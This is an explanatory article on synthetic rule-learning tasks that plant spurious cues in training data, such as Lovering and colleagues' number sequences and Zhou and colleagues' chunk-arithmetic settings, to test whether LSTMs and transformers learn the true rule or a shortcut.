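# Synthetic rule-learning tasks with planted biases: testing whether sequence models learn the true rule or a shortcut

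## The basic ideas: a known rule, a planted shortcut and a changed test set

A synthetic rule-learning task tests what a machine-learning model has learned from its training examples. Researchers write a rule, generate inputs, and label every input by that rule. They also arrange the training data so that some other property of the inputs correlates with the label. After training, they test the model on new inputs where that correlation is broken. Because they wrote the rule, they know the right answer for every input, even for inputs unlike the training data.

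The tasks imitate a common fault of models trained on real data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognised cows on grass but failed on cows elsewhere, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from some hospitals but badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

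### One task that several rules fit

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses a very small task of this kind. Each input is a sequence of ten whole numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The label is 1 if the sequence contains a 1, and 0 otherwise. In the starting training set of 200,000 sequences, half contain both a 1 and a 2, and the other half contain neither. In examples shortened to five numbers, 2 4 11 1 4 has the label 1 and 7 4 11 9 4 has the label 0.

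A model that has learned "contains a 1" and a model that has learned "contains a 2" both get every training sequence right. Testing them on sequences set aside before training does not distinguish them if those sequences come from the same generator, because each sequence still has both numbers or neither, and both rules score 100 percent.

The *true rule* is the function the experimenter wrote to assign every input its correct label, here "contains a 1". A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in training but does not determine it under the true rule, here the presence of a 2. A *planted cue* is a spurious feature that the experimenter inserted on purpose. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature and does well on the training distribution, here "contains a 2".

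The two features divide all possible sequences into four cells:

| | Contains a 2 | Contains no 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Contains a 1** | both (label 1) | target only (label 1) |
| **Contains no 1** | spurious only (label 0) | neither (label 0) |

The starting training set fills "both" and "neither" and leaves the other two cells empty. That leaves room for more than two rules. "Contains a 1 and a 2" fits the training data perfectly, and so does "contains a 1 or a 2". What each rule would score follows from the definitions:

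| Rule the model has learned | Both | Neither | Target only | Spurious only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 (true rule) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Contains a 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Contains a 1 and a 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Contains a 1 or a 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Only the two empty cells tell the rules apart, and it takes both of them to do it.

### The models and how they learn

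Sequence classification means assigning one label to an ordered list of items, such as numbers, letters or words. The experiments mostly use two kinds of neural network, LSTMs and transformers. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. At each step, it uses the current element and its previous state to compute gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1. The gates set how much of the old memory stays, how much new content enters, and how much passes to the output. After the last element, a small classifier turns the final state into a label. A transformer processes all positions of the sequence together. Each of its layers uses an operation called attention, which computes weights for every position over the other positions and mixes in their contents according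 to those weights. Modern language models are transformers. Developers usually train them first on large amounts of general text (pre-training) and may then train them further on a specific task (fine-tuning).

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. Given n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), it adjusts the model f to make the average loss

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. On the training set of "both" and "neither" sequences, all four rules in the table above can bring this average down to zero. The objective contains nothing that favours the true one.

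A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose one rule over another when the training data fit both. It can come from the design of the network, from the way training changes its weights, or from pre-training. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) make the strong claim that data never determine what a learner does on unseen inputs, so its answers there reveal its inductive bias. This bias probably depends partly on *extractability*, which is how easily a given model can learn to detect a feature. Lovering and colleagues measure extractability by description length, roughly the number of bits it takes to transmit the feature's values with the model's help. Detecting a 1 is about as easy as detecting a 2, but detecting whether the first number of a sequence equals the last is much harder for an LSTM.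 This gives a shortcut an advantage over a true rule of that kind.

### How selection makes a correlation without a wrong label

Write X for the input and Y for its label. The data then have two parts: P(X), which says how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), which says what label an input has once it is given. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it at all. *Covariate shift* is a change in which inputs occur while the correct label of each input stays the same:

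P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X), but P_train(Y|X) = P_test(Y|X).

The number task fits this description. Each sequence has the same label in training and in every test, and one that contains a 1 always has the label 1. But the relation between the label and the presence of a 2 changes. In training, all sequences that contain a 2 have the label 1. In a test set with equal numbers from all four cells, only half of them do, so the presence of a 2 no longer helps predict the label.

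Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, work out how selection alone produces such a correlation. Take a pool of data in which a feature has no bearing on the label: of 100 examples with the feature, 50 have the label 1 and 50 the label 0. Someone collecting a dataset from this pool throws out each example that has the feature and the label 0 with probability r, and draws a replacement. Of the original 100, 50 examples with label 1 remain, and on average 50(1 − r) with label 0. Hence

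P(Y = 1 | feature present) = 50 / (50 + 50(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 the value is one half, with r = 0.9 it is about 0.91, and with r = 1 the feature predicts the label perfectly. The procedure changes no labels. Gardner and colleagues add that a larger sample from the same procedure does not help, because the observed share converges to the biased value. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of responses with one marked as the better. They say that more comparisons from the same distribution do not remove the reliance on spurious features.

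How much damage covariate shift can do in principle depends on the training distribution's support, the set of inputs that can occur. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) compare the training distribution with an ideal one that contains every combination of features. They study the most compressed summary of an input that keeps everything the input reveals about its label (a minimal sufficient statistic). If the two distributions have the same support and differ only by covariate shift, the best summary for the training data is also the best for the ideal data. If the training support is smaller, the summary may include a spurious feature or lack one that the true rule needs. In the number task, as long as every sequence contains both a 1 and a 2 or neither, the presence of a 2 is as good a summary as the presence of a 1.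 Once sequences with only a 1 and sequences with only a 2 both occur, however rarely, the presence of a 1 is the only sufficient summary of the two. Zhou and colleagues don't address whether a network trained by ERM finds the best summary, which is the practical question when a finite dataset has few counterexamples.

### Four ways to plant a bias

The most direct method is perfect confounding, in which the planted cue and the feature in the true rule always occur together, as in the starting set of Lovering and colleagues. The training data then fit both equally well. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. If every green object in training is a diamond called "dax" and every purple one is a circle called "fep", a green circle could be either. They call this training condition "cue conflict", which is confusing because most researchers use the phrase for a kind of test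 set. Perfect confounding gives the purest measure of inductive bias because nothing in the training data could have corrected a model that picks the cue.

Experimenters can also let the correlation fail in some examples. Lovering and colleagues replace between 0.1 and 50 percent of the starting set with sequences that contain a 2 but no 1. The *counterexample rate* (their "s-only rate") is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature occurs without its usual label. The denominator is the whole training set, so the rate understates how often the cue is wrong when it occurs. At a rate of 10 percent, with the rest split evenly between "both" and "neither", 45 in 100 sequences contain both numbers and 10 contain only the 2. The cue is therefore right in 45 of the 55 sequences where it occurs, or 82 percent. Lovering and colleagues modelled the set-up on a language inference dataset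 in which sentence pairs that share their words are usually, but not always, labelled "entailment".

The counterexamples can come from either empty cell, and the choice affects which rules still fit the training data. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) vary the two separately and point out that examples with the cue alone are often easy to produce in practice, while examples with the target feature alone can be difficult or impossible to get. Without examples of the target feature alone, the rule "contains a 1 and a 2" still fits the training data, however many cue-only examples are added. In *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026), the labels follow a randomly drawn logical rule, and three extra variables correlate with the label in one direction in half of the examples and in the opposite direction in the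 other half. A learner that sees where the correlation flips can in principle reject these variables.

A third technique restricts the inputs instead of adding a cue. The experimenter leaves out of the training data a region of the input space where one part of the true rule would apply. Zhou and colleagues do this with sequences made of several chunks, each with a number at either end. The rule treats a chunk differently depending on which of its two numbers is larger, and in every training sequence the last chunk ends with its larger number. The other case appears in training, but only in earlier chunks. The model may learn to apply the rule for that case to the last chunk too, or it may learn a narrower rule that also fits the training data.

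Finally, a researcher can insert a token into real text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes how to sample texts from an existing dataset, insert a chosen word that determines the label, and mix the results with the original examples. A second model is trained only on the original data for comparison, and the two models should perform about equally well on the unmodified test set. The text is natural, and the researcher still knows exactly where the cue is. But the inserted word can override the text's meaning and change its label, so this is no longer covariate shift. A gentler variant uses words that the texts already contain. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) train models on restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" go with sentiment scores of 3 to 4, then reverse the relation in the test set.

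### Three test sets

An *in-distribution test* uses new examples from the same source as the training data. Passing shows only that the model has learned some rule that fits. If the model fails, it has not learned the task, so its results on the other tests provide little evidence about shortcuts.

A *cue-absent test* uses examples without the planted cue. In the number task, no sequence contains a 2, and half of them contain a 1. A model that uses the shortcut "contains a 2" answers 0 every time and scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. Its accuracy is 100 percent on the "neither" cell and 0 percent on the "target only" cell, which is why Jha and colleagues report accuracy for each cell. Passing the test shows that a model can do without the cue. Failure suggests that the model needs the cue, although removing it may also have made the inputs unfamiliar in some other way.

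A *cue-conflict test* uses examples where the planted cue and the true rule give different labels, such as sequences with a 2 and no 1. A score far below chance means that the model's answers follow the cue, since a model whose answers followed neither the cue nor the rule should score near chance. A pass means that the cue does not override the rule.

Neither changed test is enough on its own. A model that has learned "contains a 1 or a 2" passes the cue-absent test but fails the conflict test, while a model that has learned "contains a 1 and a 2" fails the cue-absent test but passes the conflict test. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore compares results on all three test sets. Its training pictures show objects whose texture matches their class with a set probability p.

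Image research has also shown how a conflict test can mislead. The standard test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another and records which of the two a network names. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the textures in those pictures also carried colour and pieces of outline. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, report that people identified the shapes correctly 78 percent of the time and the textures only 42 percent, so the two cues were not evenly matched. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that the test measures which cue a network follows when the two disagree, not how much it depends on each in ordinary recognition. Number sequences avoid the mixing of cues, since a 2 carries no trace of a 1, but their cues can still differ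 in difficulty, which the experimenter has to measure.

### Why the rule has to be known

All of this requires a correct label for inputs that the training data never contained, and for real data usually no formula supplies one. Geirhos and colleagues show the difficulty with pictures of stars and moons. In their training set, shape, position and the number of white pixels all separate the two classes. A simple network learned position, and an in-distribution test could not have revealed this. People would say that shape was the intended rule, but that is their own judgement, because all three features fit the training labels. Geirhos and colleagues write that intended solutions to complex problems are "mostly impossible to formalise", which is why people use machine learning.

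Without a formula, people can disagree about what counts as spurious. For example, film reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly favourable. Gardner and colleagues count the word as spurious if the aim is to test whether a machine understands language, but as useful evidence if the aim is just to sort reviews. Africa and Mani deliberately build faults into their models for a related reason. In naturally occurring cases, the ground truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. The number task leaves no room for dispute because the person who wrote it decided that the label depends on the 1.

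## A number-sequence task with two planted biases

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their theory of covariate shift with an artificial arithmetic task. They describe it in an appendix, since most of their paper is about group DRO, a method that trains a model to do well on the group of examples where its loss is highest. The rule takes several steps to apply, unlike "contains a 1", and they bias the training data in two separate ways. They state the rule in full, so anyone can calculate what a network would score if it had learned a different rule.

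### The task

An input has three to six chunks. Each chunk has three to five random letters from an alphabet of 26, with one integer from 1 to 10 in front of them and another behind. If a is the integer in front and b the integer behind, the chunk contributes

d = b − a if b > a, and d = 0 otherwise.

The label is the last digit of the sum of these contributions (the sum modulo 10), so it ranges from 0 to 9. The letters have no effect on the label.

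Zhou and colleagues draw an example with the chunks 8 abcd 5, 3 efidl 6 and 2 tesla 9. Under the written rule, the first chunk contributes 0 because 5 is smaller than 8, the second contributes 3 and the third contributes 7. The sum is 10, so the label is 0. The drawing shows the label 2 instead, because it counts 1 for every chunk whose second integer is larger. They probably used the written rule, since a count of at most six chunks would never reach 10. Taking the count modulo 10 would have no effect, and the labels 7, 8 and 9 would never occur. The calculations below follow the written rule.

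The model is a one-layer bidirectional LSTM, which consists of two LSTMs that read the sequence in opposite directions. It predicts the label from their final states. Such networks usually represent each integer as a separate symbol with its own learned vector. If this one does, the input does not encode that 9 is larger than 2, and the network has to learn this from the labels. Zhou and colleagues train it by ERM. They do not report the number of training sequences or the number of runs behind their ± figures. In their experiments on real data, the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs.

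### Setting 1: the last chunk always rises

In the first training set, which Zhou and colleagues call Setting 1, the second integer of the last chunk is always larger than the first. The other chunks can rise, fall or stay level. The set omits last chunks that fall or stay level, but it contains no planted cue.

The example above could be in this training set because its last chunk rises from 2 to 9. Swapping those two integers gives 8 abcd 5, 3 efidl 6, 9 tesla 2, which could not be in the set. The last chunk now contributes 0, so the correct label is 0 + 3 + 0 = 3. A network that had learned to subtract in the last chunk without checking which integer is larger would add 2 − 9 = −7 instead. Its total would be 0 + 3 − 7 = −4, so it would output 6, which is equal to −4 modulo 10.

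The network scored 99.93 ± 0.02 percent on new sequences of the same kind as the training data, but only 14.68 ± 2.60 percent on sequences whose last chunk fell or stayed level. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it had learned the "robust features" of every chunk except the last.

That conclusion could describe several rules, and they don't all lead to the same scores. The next table gives each rule's score, calculated from the task description rather than reported by Zhou and colleagues. Of the 100 possible integer pairs, 45 rise, 10 are level and 45 fall, so the reversed test draws on 55 pairs. The calculation assumes that each of these is equally likely. All the rules treat the earlier chunks correctly.

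| What the network does with the last chunk | In-distribution test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts if the result is positive, otherwise adds 0 (true rule) | 100% | 100% |
| Always subtracts | 100% | 18% |
| Adds the size of the difference, whichever integer is larger | 100% | 18% |
| Subtracts if positive, otherwise adds a random digit | 100% | 10% |
| Subtracts if positive, otherwise adds 1 | 100% | 0% |
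| Ignores it | 0% | 100% |
| *Measured by Zhou and colleagues* | *99.93%* | *14.68%* |

"Always subtract" is right on the reversed test only when the two integers are equal, as they are in 10 of the 55 pairs (18 percent). Otherwise the difference is between −9 and −1, which is never a multiple of 10. The network can't have learned "ignore the last chunk", the most literal version of missing its features. The last chunk always contributes between 1 and 9 in the training data, so a network that ignored it would get every training label wrong, although it would get every label right on the reversed test. The network must have used the last chunk but missed the condition that a falling chunk contributes zero.

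The measured 14.68 percent lies between the 18 percent for always subtracting and the 10 percent for a random digit. If the ± figure is a standard deviation over runs, 18 percent is about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean and 10 percent about 1.8 below it, so the mean doesn't settle which description is better. A network that always subtracted would score close to 18 percent in every run, given a large test set. The spread of 2.60 points therefore suggests that different runs did somewhat different things with pairs they had never seen in that position. There is no sign that the network partly applied the true rule, because applying it to some of these sequences and subtracting in the rest would have scored at least 18 percent.

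The ten labels aren't equally common either. A chunk contributes 0 in 55 percent of cases, which makes 0 the most frequent sum. If sequences of three, four, five and six chunks are equally frequent, the label is 0 in about 20 percent of the reversed test, so always answering 0 would have scored higher than the trained network.

Zhou and colleagues report only the overall accuracy, but scoring the level and falling pairs separately would be more informative. "Always subtract" gets all of the level pairs right and none of the falling ones, while a network that adds a random digit gets about 10 percent of each. The wrong answers would also help. On the sequence that ends in 9 tesla 2, "always subtract" gives 6, while adding the size of the difference gives 3 + 7 = 10, so the answer is 0.

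They introduce the two settings as cases where ERM fails even though the training data contain the information needed to learn the rule. For Setting 1 this is debatable. No training label depends on what a falling last chunk would contribute, so a learner can only get that contribution right by assuming that all chunks follow the same rule. Most people would assume this, because one rule for every chunk is the shorter description. Using the same weights at every position also pushes the bidirectional LSTM somewhat towards a single rule. But the part that reads from the right always starts with the last chunk, so it can easily treat that chunk differently. This would probably be harder for a network that only reads from the left, because the number of chunks varies and the network can't identify the last one until the sequence ends.

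### Setting 2: a marked chunk carries the answer

The training data for Setting 2 contain a planted cue. In every sequence, one chunk includes a special run of letters, such as "ab", and that chunk's contribution equals the label, so the contributions of the other chunks must add up to a multiple of 10.

In the sequence 4 kab 9, 1 rtw 8, 5 mopq 8, the chunks contribute 5, 7 and 3. These add up to 15, so the label is the last digit, 5. The contribution of the chunk marked by "ab" equals the label because the other two add up to 10. A network can therefore get the label by adding all the contributions and taking the last digit, or by finding "ab" and subtracting 4 from 9.

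Here too the labels are all correct. One could build the training set by generating sequences freely, marking a chunk at random, and throwing out every sequence in which the other chunks don't add up to a multiple of 10. If the four sequence lengths are equally common, about one in five sequences would remain. So the correlation comes from selection, like the one Gardner and colleagues describe, except that the marker shows where to find the answer and doesn't go with any particular label.

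On new sequences with the marker, the network scored 100.00 ± 0.00 percent. On sequences where every chunk had ordinary random letters, it scored 10.26 ± 0.25 percent, about what random guessing among ten labels would score. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it had learned to use the marker instead of the general rule. The general rule doesn't seem to have been too hard to learn, since the same kind of network added up three to six chunks almost without error in Setting 1, without a marker.

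The test without the marker is a cue-absent test. It shows that the network needed the marker, but not what the network did when the marker was present. A cue-conflict test would keep "ab" but choose the other chunks so that the label differs from the marked chunk's contribution. For example, 4 kab 9, 1 rtw 8, 5 mopq 6 has the contributions 5, 7 and 1, so the label is 3 while the marked chunk gives 5. The scores below are again calculations, and they assume that the cue-absent sequences come from the ordinary generator and that the conflict test leaves out every sequence in which the marked chunk's contribution equals the label.

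| What the network does | Marker present, as in training | Cue-absent test | Cue-conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds all chunks (true rule) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reads off the marked chunk; without a marker, guesses | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Reads off the marked chunk; without a marker, reads off any one chunk | 100% | about 20% | 0% |
| Reads off the marked chunk; without a marker, adds all chunks | 100% | 100% | 0% |
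| Adds all chunks if there is a marker; otherwise guesses | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| *Measured by Zhou and colleagues* | *100.00%* | *10.26%* | *not measured* |

The cue-absent result rules out the true rule, and also a network that uses the marker when it is present and the sum when it is not. The measured score is also lower than two simpler strategies would have produced. Reading off some other chunk when there was no marker would have been right about 20 percent of the time, whenever the remaining chunks happened to add up to a multiple of 10. Always answering 0 would have scored between 14 and 15 percent. Without the marker, then, the network's answers had little to do with the label.

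Two of the rules fit both measured scores. One reads off the marked chunk, and the other adds all the chunks but only works when a marker is present. The second is possible because a network can come to depend on something that was present in every training example, even when it also computes the right quantity. Only a conflict test can separate the two, since the first rule would score 0 percent and the second 100 percent. Until someone runs one, the first rule is much more plausible, because it needs only one subtraction and nothing in the training data would have rewarded the network for learning the longer sum as well. The ordinary letters in the cue-absent test were also familiar to the network, since the unmarked chunks in training had them too.

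### Minimal sufficient statistics

Zhou and colleagues use the two settings to illustrate a theorem about which features are worth learning from a given distribution. A representation T(X) is any summary of the input X. It is *sufficient* for the label Y if, once T(X) is known, the rest of the input tells nothing more about the label:

p(y | t, x) = p(y | t).

It is also *minimal* if it can be computed from every other sufficient summary.

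In their ideal distribution, every combination of label and spurious variables occurs equally often. Its minimal sufficient statistic, T_ideal, is their definition of robust features. A representation T′ contains spurious features if, on the ideal distribution, knowing T_ideal still leaves some uncertainty about T′:

H_ideal(T′(X) | T_ideal(X)) > 0.

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. In one example from language, two sentences can mean the same thing although only one contains a negation, so you can't tell from the meaning whether a sentence contains one. A model that keeps track of negation therefore keeps information beyond the robust features.

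Theorem 1 concerns training data that differ from the ideal data only by covariate shift. If T_train is the minimal sufficient statistic of the training distribution, then

H_train(T_train(X) | T_ideal(X)) = 0.

On the training inputs, T_ideal determines T_train. Under covariate shift, each input has the same label probabilities in both distributions, so T_ideal also captures all the information about the label in the training inputs. T_ideal is therefore sufficient on those inputs, and because T_train is minimal, it can be computed from T_ideal.

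The entropy in the theorem refers only to training inputs. Zhou and colleagues point out that it may still be positive on the ideal distribution, so T_train could contain spurious features there. Corollary 1 rules this out when the training and ideal distributions have the same support. If the training support is smaller, T_train may use features that merely occur together with the robust ones, as Setting 2 is meant to illustrate. It may instead carry less information than T_ideal and miss some robust features, as Setting 1 is meant to illustrate.

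#### What the theorem leaves open when a rule fixes the label

In the chunk task the label is a function of the input, y = f(x), which makes Theorem 1 much weaker than it looks. The label is a sufficient statistic, and it is minimal because every sufficient statistic must determine it. This holds on both the training distribution and the ideal one, and the minimal sufficient statistic is unique up to a renaming of its values, so Theorem 1 reduces to the statement that knowing the label leaves no uncertainty about it.

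We can't tell from the theorem how a model will extend the rule beyond the training support. In Setting 1, the true sum and the sum from "always subtract" are equal for every training input. Both are minimal sufficient statistics of the training distribution, because they differ only on inputs with zero training probability, which the definition doesn't cover. T_train has no spurious features if it is the true sum, but it has some if it is the "always subtract" sum, because several values of that sum can go with the same correct label on the ideal distribution. Both choices satisfy the theorem, so the network's failure is consistent with it, but success would have been too.

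The division into two kinds of failure doesn't fit these tasks either. On the training inputs, T_train and T_ideal both equal the label, so T_train can't carry less information than T_ideal. Setting 1 is therefore not a case of a statistic with missing information. In both settings, two functions agree on the training support and disagree outside it, and the network learned something other than the true function.

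Zhou and colleagues have a further argument, which is meant to connect the theory with ordinary training. They show that under certain assumptions ERM approximates the *information bottleneck*, a method that looks for a summary T with much information about the label and little about the rest of the input. It maximizes

I(Y; T) − β · I(X; T),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the price of keeping information about the input. They conjecture that the network in Setting 1 learned in a "lazy way", keeping the entropy of its features low by memorizing patterns and taking shortcuts.

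Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, examine this method when the input fixes the label. They prove that a copy of the label is then an optimal summary for every β from 0 to 1. This is a problem for the conjecture about laziness, because "always subtract" and the true rule give the same output on every training sequence. Their outputs therefore have the same entropy and score equally well on the objective, so the pressure to compress favors neither rule. It might still affect the intermediate steps by which a network computes its answer, but that would need a different argument. Kolchinsky and colleagues also treat ordinary classifier training as the case β = 0, where nothing explicitly rewards compression. They describe the claim that such training compresses anyway, which Zhou and colleagues rely on, as somewhat controversial.

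Corollary 1 is correct but gives limited reassurance, because it is about the distribution from which the training examples come, while a network learns from a finite sample with tiny support. If a rule fixes the label and every possible input occurs in training, the labels determine the function everywhere. But no real training set comes close to including every input. The chunk task has more than 5 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences even at its shortest length, three chunks of three letters. In Setting 1, nearly all of the in-distribution test sequences must have been new to the network, and it got 99.93 percent of them right. Sufficiency explains neither this success nor the failure on the reversed test, because both depend on the network's inductive bias.

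*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) supports this with an analysis of a linear task in which a stable feature determines the label perfectly and a shortcut feature does not. The best possible predictor for the training distribution uses only the stable feature, yet ordinary training can still rely on the shortcut. The paper attributes this to a preference for solutions that maximize the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the closest example.

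### Later work with transformers

The chunk experiment dates from 2021 and used only a small LSTM. Nobody appears to have published a replication with transformers, but several studies of related questions in transformers help in judging how far the result might carry over.

In the study closest in subject, *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on synthetic arithmetic tasks and tracked the order in which they learned the component skills. The transformers often learned these in reverse order or in parallel, rather than step by step as a person would. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the transformers matching correlations in the training data, and link it to weaker performance under controlled distribution shifts. Their findings are consistent with what the LSTM did, but they didn't test the same kind of gap.

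*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) is a better comparison for the structure of Setting 1. Abbe and colleagues train models on inputs of bits, each +1 or −1, and leave out one region of the input space. In one experiment the inputs have 15 bits and the target is the product x₀ · x₁, but the training data never contain a case where both of these bits are −1. In all the remaining cases, x₀ + x₁ − 1 equals the product. In the missing case, the product is 1 and the sum is −3. Encoder-only transformers, which read the whole input at once, learned a function very close to the sum. Abbe and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the interpolator of minimal degree, roughly the function that fits the training data while multiplying as few variables together as possible.

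If the same bias applied to the chunk task, it would favour "always subtract". On rising pairs, the degree-one polynomial b − a fits perfectly, while the true rule is not a polynomial because it has a kink where the two integers are equal. But the bias may not carry over from bits to integers. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, studied the product of two integers when at least one of them is always 1 in training. The sum of the two integers minus one fits these data as well. Their transformers sometimes learned a function of minimal degree and sometimes one of higher degree. Abbe and colleagues also found that the bias can fade in transformers with causal attention, where each position only has access to the earlier ones, as in most language models. So we can't predict from these results what a transformer would do with a falling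 last chunk.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for transformers. The task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells with the values 0 and 1 in which a fixed table gives each cell's next value from its neighbourhood. Gray withheld some table entries by excluding the cells they determine from the training loss. With 8 of 32 entries withheld, small transformers predicted them with 96.7 percent accuracy on average, and all ten runs succeeded. The transformers did worse on a table of eight entries based on parity, where every neighbourhood that differs from the withheld one in a single cell has the opposite output. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded within 50 passes through the data, although longer training helped many of the others.

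The successful transformers had indirect evidence about the withheld entries, because they predicted four consecutive steps and a wrong value for a withheld entry led to errors in later cells that counted in the loss. When Gray trained them to predict only one step, accuracy fell to 63.1 percent, about the same as the 62.5 percent from always giving the most common withheld output. A separate calculation explained the drop by showing that it takes two steps to determine the withheld outputs uniquely. Setting 1 resembles the one-step version, because no training label would change if a falling last chunk contributed something other than 0. The LSTM's failure there is therefore weak evidence about what a network could learn if the data constrained the missing case even indirectly.

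## How much counterevidence an LSTM needs before it drops a shortcut

In both settings of Zhou and colleagues, no training example contradicted the rule that the network learned. Real datasets usually contain some contradictions. In the language inference dataset on which Lovering and colleagues modelled their number task, 10 percent of the sentence pairs with shared words do not have the label "entailment". BERT, a pre-trained transformer, still learns to predict entailment from shared words when fine-tuned on these data. For example, it treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", even though a simple classifier can recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal states more than 90 percent of the time.

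Lovering and colleagues propose that a model drops a shortcut more readily when more training examples contradict it and when the target feature (the one in the true rule) is easy to detect compared with the spurious feature. They first test this on number sequences, where they can control both factors.

### Four rules and seven counterexample rates

The spurious feature is always the presence of a 2, but the true rule varies. The label is 1 if the sequence contains a 1, if its first two numbers are equal (5 5 11 12 2, shortened to five numbers), if any two neighbours are equal (11 12 3 3 2), or if the first number equals the last (7 2 11 12 7). The first rule only requires a network to recognise one symbol. The other three require it to compare two numbers that could each be any of 50,000, and the last also requires it to remember the first number until the sequence ends.

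The network is a one-layer LSTM. The starting set of 200,000 sequences again fills only the "both" and "neither" cells, and Lovering and colleagues replace between 0 and 50 percent of it with "spurious only" sequences. The test set has 1,000 sequences from each of the four cells. The next table shows what each replacement rate implies for a network that ignores the target feature. All figures in the table except the rates are calculated from the design.

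| Counterexample rate | "Spurious only" sequences | Share of sequences with a 2 that have label 1 | Training accuracy of "contains a 2" | Training accuracy of always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 50.05% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 98.0% | 99% | 50.5% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 90.5% | 95% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 20,000 | 81.8% | 90% | 55% |
| 20% | 40,000 | 66.7% | 80% | 60% |
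| 50% | 100,000 | 33.3% | 50% | 75% |

At a rate of 5 percent, the 2 is about as reliable as shared words are in the language inference dataset. Above a rate of one third, always answering 0 is more accurate than the shortcut. A network at the 50 percent rate could therefore get every "spurious only" sequence right by always answering 0, without learning anything about the target feature. It would then get every "both" sequence wrong, so its error on that cell would reveal the problem.

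### Errors in the four cells

When the rule was "contains a 1", 200 contradicting sequences among 200,000 (0.1 percent) were enough for the network to reach zero error in all four cells. This includes the "target only" cell, although no training sequence contained a 1 without a 2. The network didn't learn the rule "contains a 1 and a 2", which would have fitted the training data equally well.

The three other rules took much more evidence. At every rate, the errors were larger when the target feature was harder to detect. When the first number had to equal the last, the network did not learn to rely on the target feature alone, even when a large share of the training set contradicted the shortcut. Lovering and colleagues note in a footnote that the networks eventually did well on "both" sequences but not on "target only" ones.

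A model that succeeds on "both" sequences but fails on "target only" sequences may have learned either the plain shortcut or the conjunction, which outputs 1 only if the sequence contains a 2 and also satisfies the true rule. The plain shortcut fails on "spurious only" sequences, but the conjunction already gets them right, so adding more of them to the training data cannot correct it. The target-only error therefore mostly reflects how a network generalizes, and the spurious-only error is the better measure of whether counterexamples have worked.

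### Description length, step by step

Accuracy is a poor measure of extractability, because a network may reach the same accuracy on two features after very different amounts of training data. Lovering and colleagues instead use prequential description length. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) computed this measure for deep networks, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applied it to features in language models.

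Suppose that Alice has a list of inputs with their labels and Bob has only the inputs. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. They agree beforehand on a network, its random starting weights and a training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without any model, which costs one bit per label if there are two classes. Both of them then train the network on that block and get identical copies. Alice uses the network's predictions to encode the second block, and a label to which the network gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on both blocks, encode the third, and continue to the end. With K classes, a first block of t₁ labels and S blocks in total, the length is

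L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all labels after the first block and pᵢ is the network trained on everything sent before the block that contains label j.

Take 16 binary labels in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. Without a model they cost 16 bits. The table shows three invented cases.

| Predictions after each round of training | First 4 labels | Next 4 | Last 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
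| Gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, then 0.99 | 4 bits | 0.6 bits | 0.1 bits | 4.7 bits |
| Gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, then 0.6 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 5.9 bits | 13.9 bits |
| Is 99 percent sure each time but wrong half the time | 4 bits | 13.3 bits | 26.6 bits | about 44 bits |

A feature that the network learns from a few examples has a short code because the network predicts nearly all later labels well. A feature that it learns only after many examples has a longer code. If the network memorizes its few training examples and makes confident mistakes on new ones, the code is longer than it would be with no model.

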